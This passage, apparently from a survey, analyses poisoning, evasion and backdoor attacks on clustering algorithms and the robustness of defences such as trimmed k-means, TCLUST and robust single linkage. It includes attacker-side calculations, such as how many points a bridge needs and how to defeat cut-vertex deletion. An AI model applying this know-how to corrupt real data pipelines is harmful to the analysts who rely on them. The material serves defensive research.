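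The AMI scores also include the altered points, which matters when there are many of them. Suppose the 4,000 digit images form two equal clusters and all 400 altered images switch from one to the other, while the rest stay where they are. AMI would then be about 0.61. The transferred attacks on average linkage, complete linkage and Ward's method only lowered it to 0.69, and could have done so without moving any untouched images.

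This explanation can't be right for HDBSCAN*. If the 40 altered images in the small attack had been the only ones to switch clusters, AMI would have been about 0.93. It fell to 0.15, so many unaltered images must have switched too.

The results for DBSCAN* and single linkage are harder to interpret. On MNIST, altering ten times as many images by larger amounts did no further damage. The small attack may already have merged everything, or these algorithms may react strongly to almost any change in the data. Villani and colleagues don't report a comparison with random changes of the same size, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

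The choice of surrogate mattered too. On the newsgroup messages, poison prepared on the surrogates for DBSCAN* and single linkage left HDBSCAN* at 0.96 even in the large attack, while poison prepared on the surrogate for HDBSCAN* reduced it to 0.49. This is probably because a thin chain is enough to fool single linkage, so the search gains little by thickening one it has found, and HDBSCAN* ignores thin chains when minPts is large enough.

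### Whether the search rediscovers bridges

Villani and colleagues illustrate Sonic with a small example in which HDBSCAN* separates three clusters. The attacker moves two points from one cluster towards another. These two points act as a bridge, and HDBSCAN* merges the two clusters, including all their untouched points.

This is not surprising, because the mutation step moves points towards the other cluster. Villani and colleagues say they designed it to encourage mergers. The search still has to find how far to move each point, which features to alter and which changes to combine, but it doesn't discover bridges by itself.

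The transfer results also fit this explanation. The poison did the most damage to single linkage and related density-based methods, and the least to Ward's method, which uses all the points in both clusters to decide whether to merge them. A bridge would also explain why the size of the change mattered so much for images. If a point hasn't moved far enough to link the two groups, adding more points that fall equally short has no effect.

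The size limit is looser than it appears. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.2 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 0.2 × √784 = 5.6, and changing only 200 pixels by the same amount moves it 2.8. In the obfuscation test by Biggio and colleagues, moving images by 3 to 4 was enough to link the 3s to the 6s. If pixels in both experiments run from 0 to 1, Sonic's small attack could move images a similar distance.

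The scores alone don't prove that the large experiments produced bridges. An AMI of 0 can mean that all the clusters have merged or that they have broken into single points. HDBSCAN* could also have labelled most points as noise, which gives a score near 0 when each noise point gets its own label. Moving points out of a cluster could also thin it enough to break it up, which adding bridge points would not do. Villani and colleagues don't report Split and Merge scores or the number of clusters after each attack.

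### Attacks on trained clustering networks

Deep clustering trains a neural network to turn images into features and assign them to clusters. Once trained, the network can assign new images without being updated. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, attack such a network by altering the images it receives after training. An altered image may end up in the wrong cluster, but it can't change any other image's cluster, so the attack involves no bridges or spill-over samples.

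The network returns a probability for each cluster, not just a label. For an image x with original probabilities M, the attacker looks for a small change d that solves

maximise ‖M − C(x + d)‖ subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

where C(x + d) gives the probabilities after the change, and ε is now the limit on its total size. These probabilities can change gradually, which gives the attacker useful information even before the label changes. Chhabra and colleagues train a second network, the generator, to produce the changes. A third network learns to tell altered images from originals, and the generator learns to fool it.

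The table shows the damage as the fall in normalised mutual information (NMI) between the clusters and the true image classes. NMI is related to AMI but is not corrected for chance. The results cover three collections of photographs and two models, SPICE, a leading deep clustering model, and RUC, whose training is meant to make it robust to such changes.

| Data | SPICE | RUC |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 83.9% | 67.9% |
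| CIFAR-100 | 78.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.9% | 68.7% |

RUC's training reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Chhabra and colleagues also tried to detect the altered images as anomalies and report that this did not stop the attack either.

Their attack on Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs of faces by person, was closer to poisoning. The service clusters a whole album together, so an altered face could in principle also change how it groups other faces. Face++ returns only labels, so they used their own deep clustering model to prepare the altered photographs, then uploaded them. They report a significant drop in performance.

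*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* describes a more recent attack that combines poisoned training data with altered inputs. The attacker adds small coloured patches to some of the training images. Training makes two random variations of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and teaches the network to give them similar features. If the patch survives in both variations, the network learns to treat it as an important feature, and images with the same patch tend to end up in the same cluster.

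The network should then group ordinary images normally, but the attacker can disrupt the result by adding a patch to a new image. The patches had little effect on a network trained on clean data. On ImageNet-10, a set of photographs from ten classes, they reduced accuracy only from 89.5 to 89.0 percent. The patches therefore disrupt the poisoned network mainly because of what it learned during training.

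The experiments altered 5 to 20 percent of the training images, far more than the two images in 990 that were enough to break up the digit clusters in 2013. In the main tests, each class had its own patch, so the attacker needed to know the classes, even though the threat model gives the attacker no labels.

The proposed defence retrains the poisoned network on a small set of clean images to match the output of a clean network. It recovered much of the clustering performance without fully removing the effect of the patches. But a defender who already has a suitable clean network could often use it instead.

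## Trimmed k-means and what it can and cannot remove

Every point in a k-means cluster affects the cluster's centre, however badly it fits. Trimmed k-means leaves out a fixed share of the points, those that fit worst, and computes the centres from the rest. An attacker's deliberately placed points are harder to handle than the errors and stray observations that statisticians designed the method for.

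Gallegos and Ritter (2005), in *A robust method for cluster analysis*, define the breakdown point as the smallest share of bad outliers that makes an estimate fail. The average of n numbers has a breakdown point of 1/(n + 1), because an attacker can move it any distance by adding one number. The median has a breakdown point of about 1/2, because the attacker has to add about as many numbers as there are clean ones. For a clustering method, failure usually means that a centre ends up arbitrarily far from the clean data.

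One added point is always enough to make k-means fail in this sense. Suppose the attacker adds a point at a distance L from the nearest clean point. If it shares a cluster with any clean point, those two points add at least L²/2 to the total squared distance. If it has its own centre, the total can be as low as T, the smallest total squared distance for the clean data with K − 1 centres, which does not depend on L. Once L²/2 exceeds T, the best grouping gives the added point its own centre and leaves K − 1 for the clean data. The breakdown point of k-means is therefore 1/(n + 1) on every data set.

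Replacing squared distances with plain distances helps only a little, because a sufficiently distant point can still take over a centre. In the earlier example of two tight clusters of 50 points that lie 10 apart, one added point has to be more than 500 away to do this with plain distances, compared with 50.5 for k-means. Ten added points have to be more than 50 away, compared with 17.3.

When one estimates a single centre, a penalty that grows no faster than the distance gives a robust result. García-Escudero and Gordaliza (1999), in *Robustness properties of k means and trimmed k means*, found it surprising that this is not true with several centres. The method can place a centre on a distant point, which then adds no penalty. Another variant of k-means uses a penalty from outlier detection in regression, and *Robust k-means*, a theoretical analysis from 2016, shows that two outliers are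 enough to break it.

### Leaving out the worst-fitting points

To trim a single list of numbers, we remove some of the largest and some of the smallest. Points with several features are harder to trim because they have no single order from smallest to largest. Points between two clusters may also need trimming, even though their value on each feature is ordinary.

Cuesta-Albertos, Gordaliza and Matrán (1997), in *Trimmed k-means*, therefore let the data determine which points to leave out. They called this impartial trimming. The analyst chooses the number of clusters K and a trimming share α, and the method looks for the grouping that makes

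Σₖ Σ_{x ∈ Cₖ} ‖x − mₖ‖²

as small as possible. Here C₁, …, C_K are the clusters and m₁, …, m_K are their centres. A further set, C₀, contains the trimmed points. It has αn points, rounded down to a whole number, and they add nothing to the sum. The method chooses the trimmed set, the clusters and the centres together.

*Trimmed k-means* includes a proof that the centres converge to fixed values as a random sample grows. *A central limit theorem for multivariate generalized trimmed k-means* (García-Escudero, Gordaliza and Matrán, 1999) describes how the centres vary from one random sample to the next. Neither result covers points that someone has chosen deliberately.

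Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large data sets. *Robustness and Outliers* gives an approximate algorithm, which adds one step to ordinary k-means:

1. Choose K starting centres at random.
2. Measure the distance from every point to its nearest centre, and set aside the αn points with the largest distances.
3. Assign each remaining point to its nearest centre.
4. Move each centre to the average of its assigned points.
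5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the centres stop moving.
6. Start again from other random centres, and keep the result with the lowest total.

A point set aside in one round can return in the next, because the algorithm measures all the distances again.

The restarts in step 6 matter for security. Suppose the attacker adds a pile of ten points 60 away from two tight clusters of 50 points each, and the analyst trims ten points. If the starting centres are random data points, about one run in six starts with exactly one of its two centres on the pile. The pile's distance to that centre is 0, so the algorithm never trims it, and instead trims ten genuine points and merges the two real clusters. This grouping has a total above 2,000, while trimming the pile gives a total near 0, so an analyst who restarts several times will almost certainly find the better grouping.

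#### k-means--

Chawla and Gionis (2013), in *k-means--* (pronounced "k means minus minus"), proposed nearly the same method without citing the 1997 paper. The analyst specifies the number of outliers, ℓ, instead of a share, and the algorithm returns those ℓ points along with the clusters, for people who want to find both. Chawla and Gionis proved that no step raises the total, so the algorithm stops at a local optimum. They also proved that finding the best solution is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for all data sets. They extended the method to Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures for which the average is still the best centre.

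Chawla and Gionis's largest test used 494,021 network connections, labelled as normal traffic or as various kinds of intrusion. They treated the three largest classes as clusters and the other 20, about 1.7 percent of the data, as outliers. With ℓ set to 8,400, between 56 and 59 percent of the points that the algorithm removed were true outliers. It therefore removed about 3,500 connections that belonged to the three largest classes and left about as many outliers in the data. This had little effect on the clusters, where nearly 99 percent of the points belonged to their cluster's most common class.

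Two of the three large classes, which together made up 78 percent of the connections, were intrusions that the algorithm was supposed to keep. Trimming finds points that fit the clusters badly, so it misses malicious points that are numerous and similar to each other.

### What the robustness results assume

García-Escudero and Gordaliza compared k-means with trimmed k-means on three measures. The first, qualitative robustness, requires that a slight change in the data's distribution changes the estimated centres only slightly. K-means lacks this property when K is 2 or more, while trimmed k-means has it whenever its best solution is unique.

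They also studied the influence function, which describes how far a tiny amount of contamination at a given position moves the centres. For trimmed k-means, this effect is bounded. According to a summary in *Modelling Data Dispersion Degree in Automatic Robust Estimation* (2014), contamination outside all the clusters has practically no influence.

The breakdown point depends on the data. If K − 1 clusters fit the clean data almost as well as K clusters do, a few distant points can pull one centre away with little loss of fit. García-Escudero and Gordaliza therefore proposed comparing methods on "well clustered" data sets. Gallegos and Ritter (2009), in *Trimming algorithms for clustering contaminated grouped data and their robustness*, describe the high breakdown point on such data as a conjecture that the earlier papers based on empirical studies. In their 2005 paper, they had proved, for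 a related method in which all clusters have the same shape, that the centres are robust if the clusters meet a separation condition.

Under such conditions, as the data set grows, the breakdown point approaches the trimming share α for trimmed methods and 0 for the untrimmed versions.

No clustering method can withstand a larger share of attack points than the smallest cluster's share of the data. For example, an analyst might ask for three clusters and trim five points from data with clusters of 50, 50 and 5 points. The attacker adds five identical points far from everything else. If the algorithm trims them, the total it minimises includes the spread of all three real clusters. If it instead trims the small real cluster and gives the attack points a centre, the total includes only the spread of the two large clusters, because identical points have no spread. This total is lower, so the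 algorithm trims the real cluster. *Robust Bregman Clustering* (2018) describes the same exchange, in which an added cluster becomes "signal" and a small genuine one becomes "noise".

#### The loss of a single cluster

The clustering distance d_c gives little weight to the loss of a small cluster. In a data set of 105 points, merging a cluster of 5 into one of 50 changes less than 5 percent of the pairs. Hennig argues that robustness differs between clusters in the same data set, and his dissolution point measures it for each cluster separately.

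To apply it, compare an original cluster C with each new cluster D, counting only the original points. Their Jaccard similarity is

γ(C, D) = |C ∩ D| / |C ∪ D|

which is the number of points in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them. C has dissolved if no new cluster has a similarity to it above 1/2. The dissolution point is the smallest share of added points that can cause this.

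When clusters of 50 and 5 points merge, the larger has a similarity of 50/55 = 0.91 to the merged cluster and survives, while the smaller has a similarity of 0.09 and dissolves. When two clusters of 50 merge, both have a similarity of exactly 1/2 and both dissolve. A cluster that the algorithm trims completely also dissolves, since none of its points is in any new cluster.

Hennig proved that trimmed k-means protects well-separated clusters from dissolving, while k-means with a fixed K does not. Single linkage at a fixed cutoff also protects them if the gaps between clusters are wide.

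The dissolution point also shows damage that the influence function misses. *Robustness and Outliers* describes an analyst who asks for three clusters in data with four clear groups. For example, four tight groups of 50 points might lie on a line, with gaps of 10, 12 and 10.04. Merging the first two groups adds 2,500 to the within-cluster sum of squares and merging the last two adds 2,520, so the algorithm merges the first two. An attacker then places one point in the middle of the 10.04 gap, while more distant outliers already use up the trimming quota.

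If the last two groups merge, the new point lies on their common centre and adds nothing, so the total stays at 2,520. If they stay apart, the point adds about 25, for a total of about 2,525. The algorithm therefore now merges the last two groups and separates the first two. One point among 200 has dissolved all three original clusters, but every centre is still within the range of the data, and this does not count as a failure under the breakdown point.

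### Clusters of unequal shape

Trimmed k-means assumes round clusters with equal spread and tends to produce clusters of similar size. If the data contain one compact cluster and one elongated cluster, it may split the elongated one or trim its ends.

García-Escudero and colleagues introduced TCLUST to remove these assumptions, in *A general trimming approach to robust Cluster Analysis* (2008). TCLUST describes each cluster by a normal distribution with its own centre mₖ, covariance matrix Sₖ and weight pₖ. It chooses these, the clusters and the trimmed points to maximise

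Σₖ Σ_{x ∈ Cₖ} log(pₖ φ(x; mₖ, Sₖ))

where φ is the density of the normal distribution. As before, the trimmed points do not count.

Without a further rule this problem has no solution. A cluster could shrink around a single point, where its density would become infinite. TCLUST therefore limits how much the spread may differ between clusters and between directions. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along the cluster's main directions, and TCLUST requires that

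largest eigenvalue of any cluster / smallest eigenvalue of any cluster ≤ c

With c = 1, all clusters are round and equally spread, and TCLUST becomes trimmed k-means with weights for cluster size. With c = 9, one cluster can be up to three times as wide as another. *Extending TCLUST to higher dimensions* (2026) notes that for a single cluster and a large c, the method becomes the minimum covariance determinant, an older robust estimate that searches for the most compact subset of a given size.

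A loose limit gives an attacker more options. Gallegos and Ritter drew 20 points from two round clusters, with no outliers, and looked for the best grouping without a limit. The best-scoring one grouped together a few points that happened to lie almost on a straight line. Nine such accidental groupings scored better than the true one. The true clusters differed in spread by a factor of at most 1.69 in any direction, while every accidental grouping involved a factor of at least 2,757. These figures use their own limit, which compares the clusters direction by direction and does not depend on the units of the features.

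An attacker could add a few nearly collinear points, which trimming would not remove because they fit their own narrow cluster extremely well. A strict limit on cluster spread prevents this, but it also rules out genuine clusters that are very narrow or very wide.

Ruwet, García-Escudero and Gordaliza showed in 2013 that TCLUST withstands a share of contamination equal to its trimming share if the data are sufficiently well clustered.

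### Three kinds of poison

Trimming works differently against the k-means attacks described so far, depending on whether they put poison far outside the clusters, in the gap between them, or on top of another cluster.

#### Points far away

Take the two tight clusters of n = 50 points at a distance D = 10 again. The attacker piles m points together at a distance L from the nearer cluster, and the algorithm trims t points. It can trim t of the attack points and keep the real clusters apart, which leaves m − t attack points in the nearer cluster. Alternatively, it can give the pile a centre, merge the real clusters and trim t genuine points. The second option is cheaper when

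L > D√((n − t)(n + m − t) / ((2n − t)(m − t)))

With t = 0 this is the centre-capture formula for ordinary k-means. The table shows the distance that ten attack points need.

| Points trimmed | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 22.8 |
| 8 | 34.5 |
| 9 | 47.9 |
| 10 | No distance is enough |

Trimming fully blocks the attack if t is at least m and the algorithm finds the best solution. If m exceeds t, the attack is as strong as the m − t remaining points would be without trimming, or slightly stronger, because the algorithm can also trim genuine points to lower the objective of the merged solution. An attacker who knows t can compensate by adding t extra points.

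*Robust Trimmed k-means* (2021) points out that improvements to k-means also apply to methods that use it as a step, including spectral clustering. Chawla and Gionis used an improved k-means in this way on 479 hurricane tracks, asking for three clusters and ten outliers. Several of the outliers were storms that curved away towards Europe.

This kind of trimming comes too late to help against the detached pair of points from the section on spectral clustering. With two clusters, the eigenvectors separate the pair from everything else and give all the points in the real groups A and B the same coordinates, so trimming the pair cannot separate A from B. The defender would have to remove the pair before computing the eigenvectors, or compute more of them.

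#### Points in the gap

Five points halfway between the two tight clusters are at distance 5 from either centre, farther than any genuine point is from its own centre. The algorithm trims them first, and the centres stay where they were. In a similar example in *Robustness and Outliers*, trimmed k-means with α = 0.1 removed the bridge points between three groups and found all three groups.

The benefit is small, because points in the gap barely move k-means centres anyway.

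Trimming may also miss such points when the clusters are wide and the data have many features. Suppose the centres are still 10 apart, but the data have ten features and each cluster has a standard deviation of 2.5 on every one. Genuine points then typically lie about 2.5 × √10 ≈ 7.9 from their centre, while the midpoint is only 5 from both centres. About 95 percent of genuine points lie farther from their centre than the midpoint does, so the algorithm would trim genuine points and keep the bridge. This hardly matters for k-means, but someone who used trimmed k-means to clean the data before running single linkage could leave in a bridge that still joins the clusters.

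#### Points moved onto another centre

The spill-over theorem of Chhabra and colleagues uses an altered point that lands exactly on the centre of the cluster it joins. Its distance to that centre is 0, so trimmed k-means never removes it while any other point lies farther from its own centre, and the trimming quota is used up on genuine points.

In the experiments, the altered point may have stopped short of the centre, but in both k-means tests more than a quarter of the data had a lower depth than it did. A defender who trimmed 10 percent of the data would therefore probably have kept it, although trimmed k-means removes points by their distance to a centre, not their depth.

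Trimming can still reduce spill-over by removing the points that made the clustering unstable. In the earlier example of one point at 0, two at 6 and eight at 10, moving one 6 to 10 made the untouched 6 join the 10s.

Trimming one point changes the result even on the clean data. The algorithm removes the 0, which leaves {6, 6} and the eight 10s as clusters, with a total of 0. After the attack, the data consist of a 0, a 6 and nine 10s. Removing either the 0 or the 6 now gives a total of 0, so the starting centres decide which one goes. If the centres start at 0 and 10, the algorithm trims the 6. In either case, the untouched 6 does not join the 10s, so the defender avoids a wrong assignment but still loses a genuine point.

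Trimming can also make spill-over possible, as in a slightly larger data set with two points at 0, three at 6 and twelve at 10. The algorithm forms two clusters and trims one point. The attacker again moves one point from 6 to 10. The table shows the total for the two best groupings before and after the move.

| Grouping | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One 0 with the 6s, the 10s apart, the other 0 trimmed | 27.0 | 24.0 |
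| Both 0s together, the 6s with the 10s, one 6 trimmed | 27.4 | 14.9 |

Before the attack, trimmed k-means puts all the 6s in a cluster with a 0. Afterwards, it trims one of the two untouched 6s and puts the other with the 10s. Ordinary k-means groups the 6s with the 10s before and after the attack, so on these data the attack moves untouched points only if the defender trims. As in the example with four groups, the clean data had two very different groupings with almost the same total.

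### Choosing how much to trim

The analyst has to set α without knowing how many points the attacker controls. If α is too low, some of the distant points remain. If it is too high, the algorithm discards genuine data, possibly unevenly.

Suppose unpoisoned data on a line form two clusters of 50 points and a distant cluster of 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst asks for three clusters and trims five points. Keeping all three clusters and trimming the five most extreme points gives a sum of squared distances to the centres of about 74. Trimming the whole small cluster and using its centre to split a large one gives about 67, so the algorithm does that. If the analyst trimmed only four points, the remaining distant point would greatly increase the sum for this option, so the algorithm would keep the small cluster. *Robustness and Outliers* therefore advises against trimming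 a larger share of the data than the smallest cluster of interest contains.

A real example in the same chapter involves 200 old Swiss bank notes, half of them genuine and half forged. The analysts asked TCLUST for two clusters and trimmed 8 percent, or 16 notes. The trimmed notes included 15 forgeries that followed a different pattern from the other forgeries. Losing them may not matter to someone separating genuine notes from forged ones, but an investigator looking for separate forgers would have lost a relevant group.

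For malware, the limit can be very low. In the Bodmas collection, described in the section on Malheur, an average family makes up at most 0.17 percent of the files, and many families must be smaller. A trimming share that is safe for an average family lets the defender discard about 230 files. If an attacker can submit more than that, trimming cannot remove them all.

Several methods help an analyst choose α. Gallegos and Ritter suggest running the algorithm with different quotas and keeping the result whose clusters best match the tails of a normal distribution. *Robustness and Outliers* recommends plotting the quality of the fit against α for various values of K. If there are distant outliers, the curve improves sharply at first, then levels off once the algorithm has trimmed them. In a cluster of 50 points, a point at a distance of 15 adds about 220 to the sum of squares, while a genuine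 point at 2.5 adds about 6.

An attacker can avoid producing this signal. Removing a point that sits on a centre improves nothing, so such a point does not show in the curve. A compact group of attack points may look like a small cluster and lead the analyst to raise K instead of α. *Choice of trimming proportion and number of clusters in robust clustering* (2023) describes this ambiguity between small clusters and groups of outliers as one reason choosing K is so difficult. Any rule has to include a judgement about how small a cluster can be.

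Chawla and Gionis used 43,500 records from the shuttle data set to test the effect of a wrong quota, asking for ten clusters. Four rare classes made up about 175 of the records.

| Points removed | Share that belonged to rare classes | Rare records found | Purity of the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 20.7% | 18 | 96.3% |
| 175 | 15.5% | 27 | 94.5% |
| 348 | 11.2% | 39 | 94.5% |

Purity, the share of points in the most common class of their cluster, changed little, so a wrong quota did not ruin the clustering. But even with twice the correct quota, the algorithm missed more than three quarters of the rare records. Those records resembled the common ones, and an attacker who wanted to avoid trimming would make the poisoned points resemble them too.

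### Tests and recent theory

No experiment appears to have tested trimmed k-means against deliberately crafted poison. Chawla and Gionis drew the outliers in their artificial data uniformly at random, up to half of all points, and used rare classes as the outliers in their real data. Biggio and colleagues and Chhabra and colleagues crafted their poison but used it against untrimmed methods. A simple first test would repeat the suspicion-free attack against trimmed k-means, scoring each trial change on the trimmed result. The calculations for far points, gap points and moved points suggest what to expect, but they use tiny or idealised data sets.

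Theorists have studied a related problem in which an algorithm may leave out z points and has to get close to the best possible total. *Simple KNN-Based Outlier Detection Achieves Robust Clustering* (2026) proves a guarantee for a very simple method: remove the points that are farthest from their nearest neighbours, then run any standard k-means algorithm on the rest. If every cluster in the best solution has at least cz points, the result satisfies

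total ≤ Φ(c) × β × best possible total

Both totals leave out the z worst points. The factor β measures how close the chosen k-means algorithm comes to the best solution on ordinary data. Φ(c) is a constant that depends only on c and is larger than (1 + √(2/(c − 1)))², which is 4 for c = 3 and 1.44 for c = 51. Larger clusters therefore allow a stronger guarantee.

The theorem makes no assumption about where the outliers come from, so it also holds when an attacker has placed them. But it compares the result with the best trimmed clustering of the poisoned data, which is already wrong if the attacker has moved points onto another cluster's centre. The theorem also limits only the total, not which points are grouped together. In the example with seventeen points, two groupings put the 6s in different clusters but had totals of 27.0 and 27.4, so an algorithm could return either and easily satisfy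 the theorem.

A guarantee of this kind doesn't show that the method finds outliers well in practice. Chawla and Gionis compared k-means-- with a standard nearest-neighbour method on a sample of 50,000 network connections. Of the points k-means-- flagged, 61 percent were true outliers, compared with 24 to 33 percent for the nearest-neighbour method.

Malik, Kargin and Hassibi (2026), in *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering*, use a worst-case objective instead of trimming. They choose centres that minimise the worst average squared distance over all data distributions within a given radius of the observed one. The radius is measured in Wasserstein-2 distance, the root mean square distance that points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The method gives each point a smoothly varying weight for every cluster instead of a single label. They report substantial gains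 in detecting outliers and resisting noise.

This measure suits small errors in many points better than one extreme point. In the example of two tight clusters of 50, a single attack point 50.5 away puts the poisoned data at a Wasserstein-2 distance of about 5 from the clean data. Moving every clean point to the middle of the gap, so that the two clusters coincide, also gives a distance of 5. A radius large enough to allow for that attack point would therefore also include distributions in which the two clusters no longer exist.

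## Hierarchical methods that resist bridges

Single linkage is easy to bridge because it needs only one close pair of points to merge two clusters. Biggio and colleagues suggest that methods based on averages or density might resist poisoning better, but they did not test any. Several hierarchical methods require more evidence for a merger, and each raises the number of points an attacker needs.

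### Counting neighbours before linking

In 1969, Wishart proposed a change to single linkage that he called mode analysis. When the algorithm links points at distance r, it considers only points with at least k neighbours within r. At small r, only points in the densest regions qualify. A lone bridge point has few neighbours, so the algorithm excludes it until r is large enough to reach one of the clusters.

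Wishart gave no proof that this works and no rule for choosing k. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2010), in *Rates of convergence for the cluster tree*, supplied the first guarantees for a more general version, now known as robust single linkage. It has a second parameter, α, and works as follows at each radius r:

1. Keep the points that have at least k points within r, themselves included.
2. Link two of these points if they are at most αr apart.
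3. Treat each connected group as a cluster.

Letting r grow from zero produces the tree. With k = 2 and α = 1, this procedure is single linkage. With α = 1 and a larger k, it is essentially Wishart's method, and also the one HDBSCAN* uses to build its tree when minPts equals k.

#### What the theorem covers

Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014), in *Consistent procedures for cluster tree estimation and pruning*, prove that the method recovers clusters from a random sample of n points in d dimensions. They assume that every path between two regions A and B crosses a barrier. Within a distance σ of the barrier, the density must stay below 1 − ε times the lowest density within σ of A and B. The analyst chooses α between √2 and 2, and

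k ≥ C × (d log n / ε²) × log²(1/δ)

where C is a constant. If the sample is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a radius at which all the sampled points of A are connected, all those of B are connected, and no chain joins A to B.

This allows a lot of random noise. With ε = 0.5, the space between the clusters can be almost half as dense as the clusters. Single linkage has no such guarantee in two or more dimensions, as Hartigan showed in 1981. A chain of stray points may well link A to B before single linkage has connected all of A.

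The paper uses the term "thin bridge" for a narrow neck inside one genuine cluster, which a small sample might miss. The distance σ rules out necks too narrow to detect, but it does not limit what an attacker can insert between two clusters.

The proof assumes random sampling because it relies on the number of points in every ball being close to the number expected from the density. An attacker can put k points in a ball where none are expected. If the attacker supplies a steady share of all submissions, the bridge becomes part of the density that the method estimates, and a larger sample only makes the method more likely to find the bridge. *Beyond Hartigan Consistency* (2015) proves that robust single linkage also converges under a stricter measure, which compares the heights at which points merge, but this result assumes random sampling too.

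#### What a bridge costs

Suppose two clusters on a line have facing edges at 0 and 4, with at least k − 1 points at each edge, and the algorithm links points up to 1 apart. The table shows the fewest attack points that can join the clusters. In each case the radius r is 1/α, which keeps the maximum link length αr at 1.

| Method | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | 3 | 3 |
| α = 1 | 5 | 20 |
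| α = √2 | 7 | 22 |
| α = 2 | 8 | 23 |

The number of points an attacker needs depends mainly on k, as it did for DBSCAN. A larger α means the attacker needs a few more points, because the k neighbours have to fit into a smaller ball, but it mainly serves to keep genuine clusters connected. The proof for α = 1 requires a k that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in ten dimensions.

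In the theorem, k grows only with the logarithm of n. If a data set grows from a thousand points to a million, k doubles, and so does the number of points an attacker needs to bridge a given gap. Those points' share of the data still falls to about 1/500 of what it was.

If a defender can limit the attacker to m points, setting k above m guarantees that no link can cross a gap between clusters that is wider than (2 + α)r and contains no clean points. An attack point farther than r from all clean points has at most m points in its neighbourhood, too few to take part. Every point that takes part therefore lies within r of a clean one, which leaves the remaining gap too wide to link across.

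With this protection, the defender loses every cluster with fewer than k points. The 40 clusters in the Malheur test had about 39 samples each on average. Resisting an attack that makes up 5 percent of the data, about 82 samples, would require k = 83, and at most 18 clusters of that size could exist. The theorem's formula requires an even larger k. With 85 features and 1,565 samples, d log n alone is about 625, and no family in Malheur's reference set has more than 300 samples.

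The most direct evidence comes from Villani and colleagues, who severely damaged HDBSCAN*'s clustering by altering 1 percent of the digit images. HDBSCAN* builds the same tree as Wishart's method, but its automatic choice of clusters may have contributed to the damage. The experiments do not cover robust single linkage with α of √2 or more, the range in which the theorem holds.

### Comparing whole neighbourhoods

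Balcan, Liang and Gupta (2014), in *Robust Hierarchical Clustering*, prove a guarantee that covers deliberately placed points. They allow a share ν of the n points to be bad. These points "could be extremely malicious" and may even have the highest possible similarity to every other point.

The remaining points must satisfy a condition called the good-neighbourhood property. For any good point x whose cluster contains s good points, all but βn of the s good points nearest to x must belong to that cluster. (Balcan and colleagues write α for this share, but it is unrelated to the α in robust single linkage.) The condition covers only good points, so an attacker cannot break it by adding points. A point that the attacker alters counts as bad.

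If the smallest cluster has more than 6(ν + β)n points, their algorithm returns a tree from which one can select clusters that place every good point correctly. It works as follows:

1. List the t nearest neighbours of every point. At the start, t is just above 6(ν + β)n.
2. Link two points if their lists have at least t − 2(ν + β)n entries in common.
3. Connect two single points if they have more than (ν + β)n linked neighbours in common. If at least one side is already a larger group, use the median test described below.
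4. Merge connected groups if they contain at least 4(ν + β)n points in total.
5. Raise t by one and repeat until one group remains.

Suppose a three-point bridge lies between two tight clusters of 50 points each, and β = 0. The algorithm starts with t = 19 and links two points if they share at least 13 neighbours. The middle bridge point's nearest neighbours are the three bridge points and about eight points from each cluster. It therefore shares at most about eight neighbours with a point deep inside either cluster, so the algorithm does not link them. The outer two bridge points may join the clusters next to them, but that does no harm.

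The median test protects later mergers. For each pair of points, one from each group, the algorithm counts the linked neighbours the two points share within the two groups. It connects the groups if the median count exceeds a quarter of their combined size. In any group that contains good points, at least three quarters of the points are good. Between two such groups, at least 9 in 16 pairs therefore consist of two good points. Because these pairs are the majority, a few attack points with unusual neighbours cannot determine the median.

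#### How many points the attacker needs

If β = 0, the theorem holds as long as the smallest cluster has more than six times as many points as the attacker adds. The attacker can therefore add up to eight points in total when clusters have 50 points each, however they are divided between links, and up to 833 when clusters have 5,000. The number of attack points that a density requirement with a fixed k can withstand does not grow with cluster size.

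The guarantee also depends on the number of clusters. In the 2013 digit experiment, each cluster had 330 images and the attacker added at most ten more. The theorem would cover that attack if fewer than about 45 of the 330 nearest neighbours of each image showed a different digit. If the Malheur data were split into 40 equal clusters of 39 samples, the theorem would cover at most six attack samples, far fewer than the attack used.

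The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so an attack that exceeds the limit may still fail. But the analyst has to choose ν and β without knowing how many points are bad, and Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that good results require tuning both. The analyst also has to select the right clusters from the tree, and an attacker could target the selection rule.

Complete and average linkage do not offer the same protection. Balcan and colleagues construct an example with eight topics in which each document is most similar to one document on a different topic. For example, each document about algorithms is paired with one about squash. Single, complete and average linkage all begin by merging these pairs, and later mergers cannot separate them. The new algorithm succeeds because each document has only one misleading neighbour. Ordinary distances rule out such an extreme case, since two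 points in the same place are equally far from everything else.

Balcan and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed other hierarchical methods on several real data sets and tolerated noise well on artificial ones. Because those comparisons concern noise, they do not show how the method performs against an attack that uses more points than the theorem allows. The method also scales poorly. In theory, even with the fastest known matrix multiplication, ten times as much data takes about 2,300 times as long.

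### Deleting the points that hold a cluster together

A defender could keep single linkage and look for bridges in its output by building a graph with an edge between any two points at most h apart, where h is the cutoff. Deleting any point in a three-point bridge disconnects the two original clusters. Such a point is a cut vertex, and standard algorithms find all cut vertices quickly.

The defender cannot delete every cut vertex, because clean data contain them too. If 100 genuine points lie on a line and each is linked only to its immediate neighbours, 98 of them are cut vertices. Deleting only cut vertices with many points on both sides would spare those that connect a single straggler, but it would still break this line into pieces.

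An attacker who knows about the rule can submit each bridge point twice. The bridge then has six points instead of three, and no single deletion breaks it. If the defender looks for any set of up to q points whose deletion separates two large groups, the attacker needs q + 1 separate chains. Menger's theorem, a standard result about graphs, shows that fewer chains are never enough. For a gap g with no clean points in it, the minimum is therefore

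(q + 1) × (⌈g/h⌉ − 1)

attack points, provided that each cluster has enough points at its edge for the chains to attach separately. With q = 4, a three-point bridge becomes a fifteen-point bridge.

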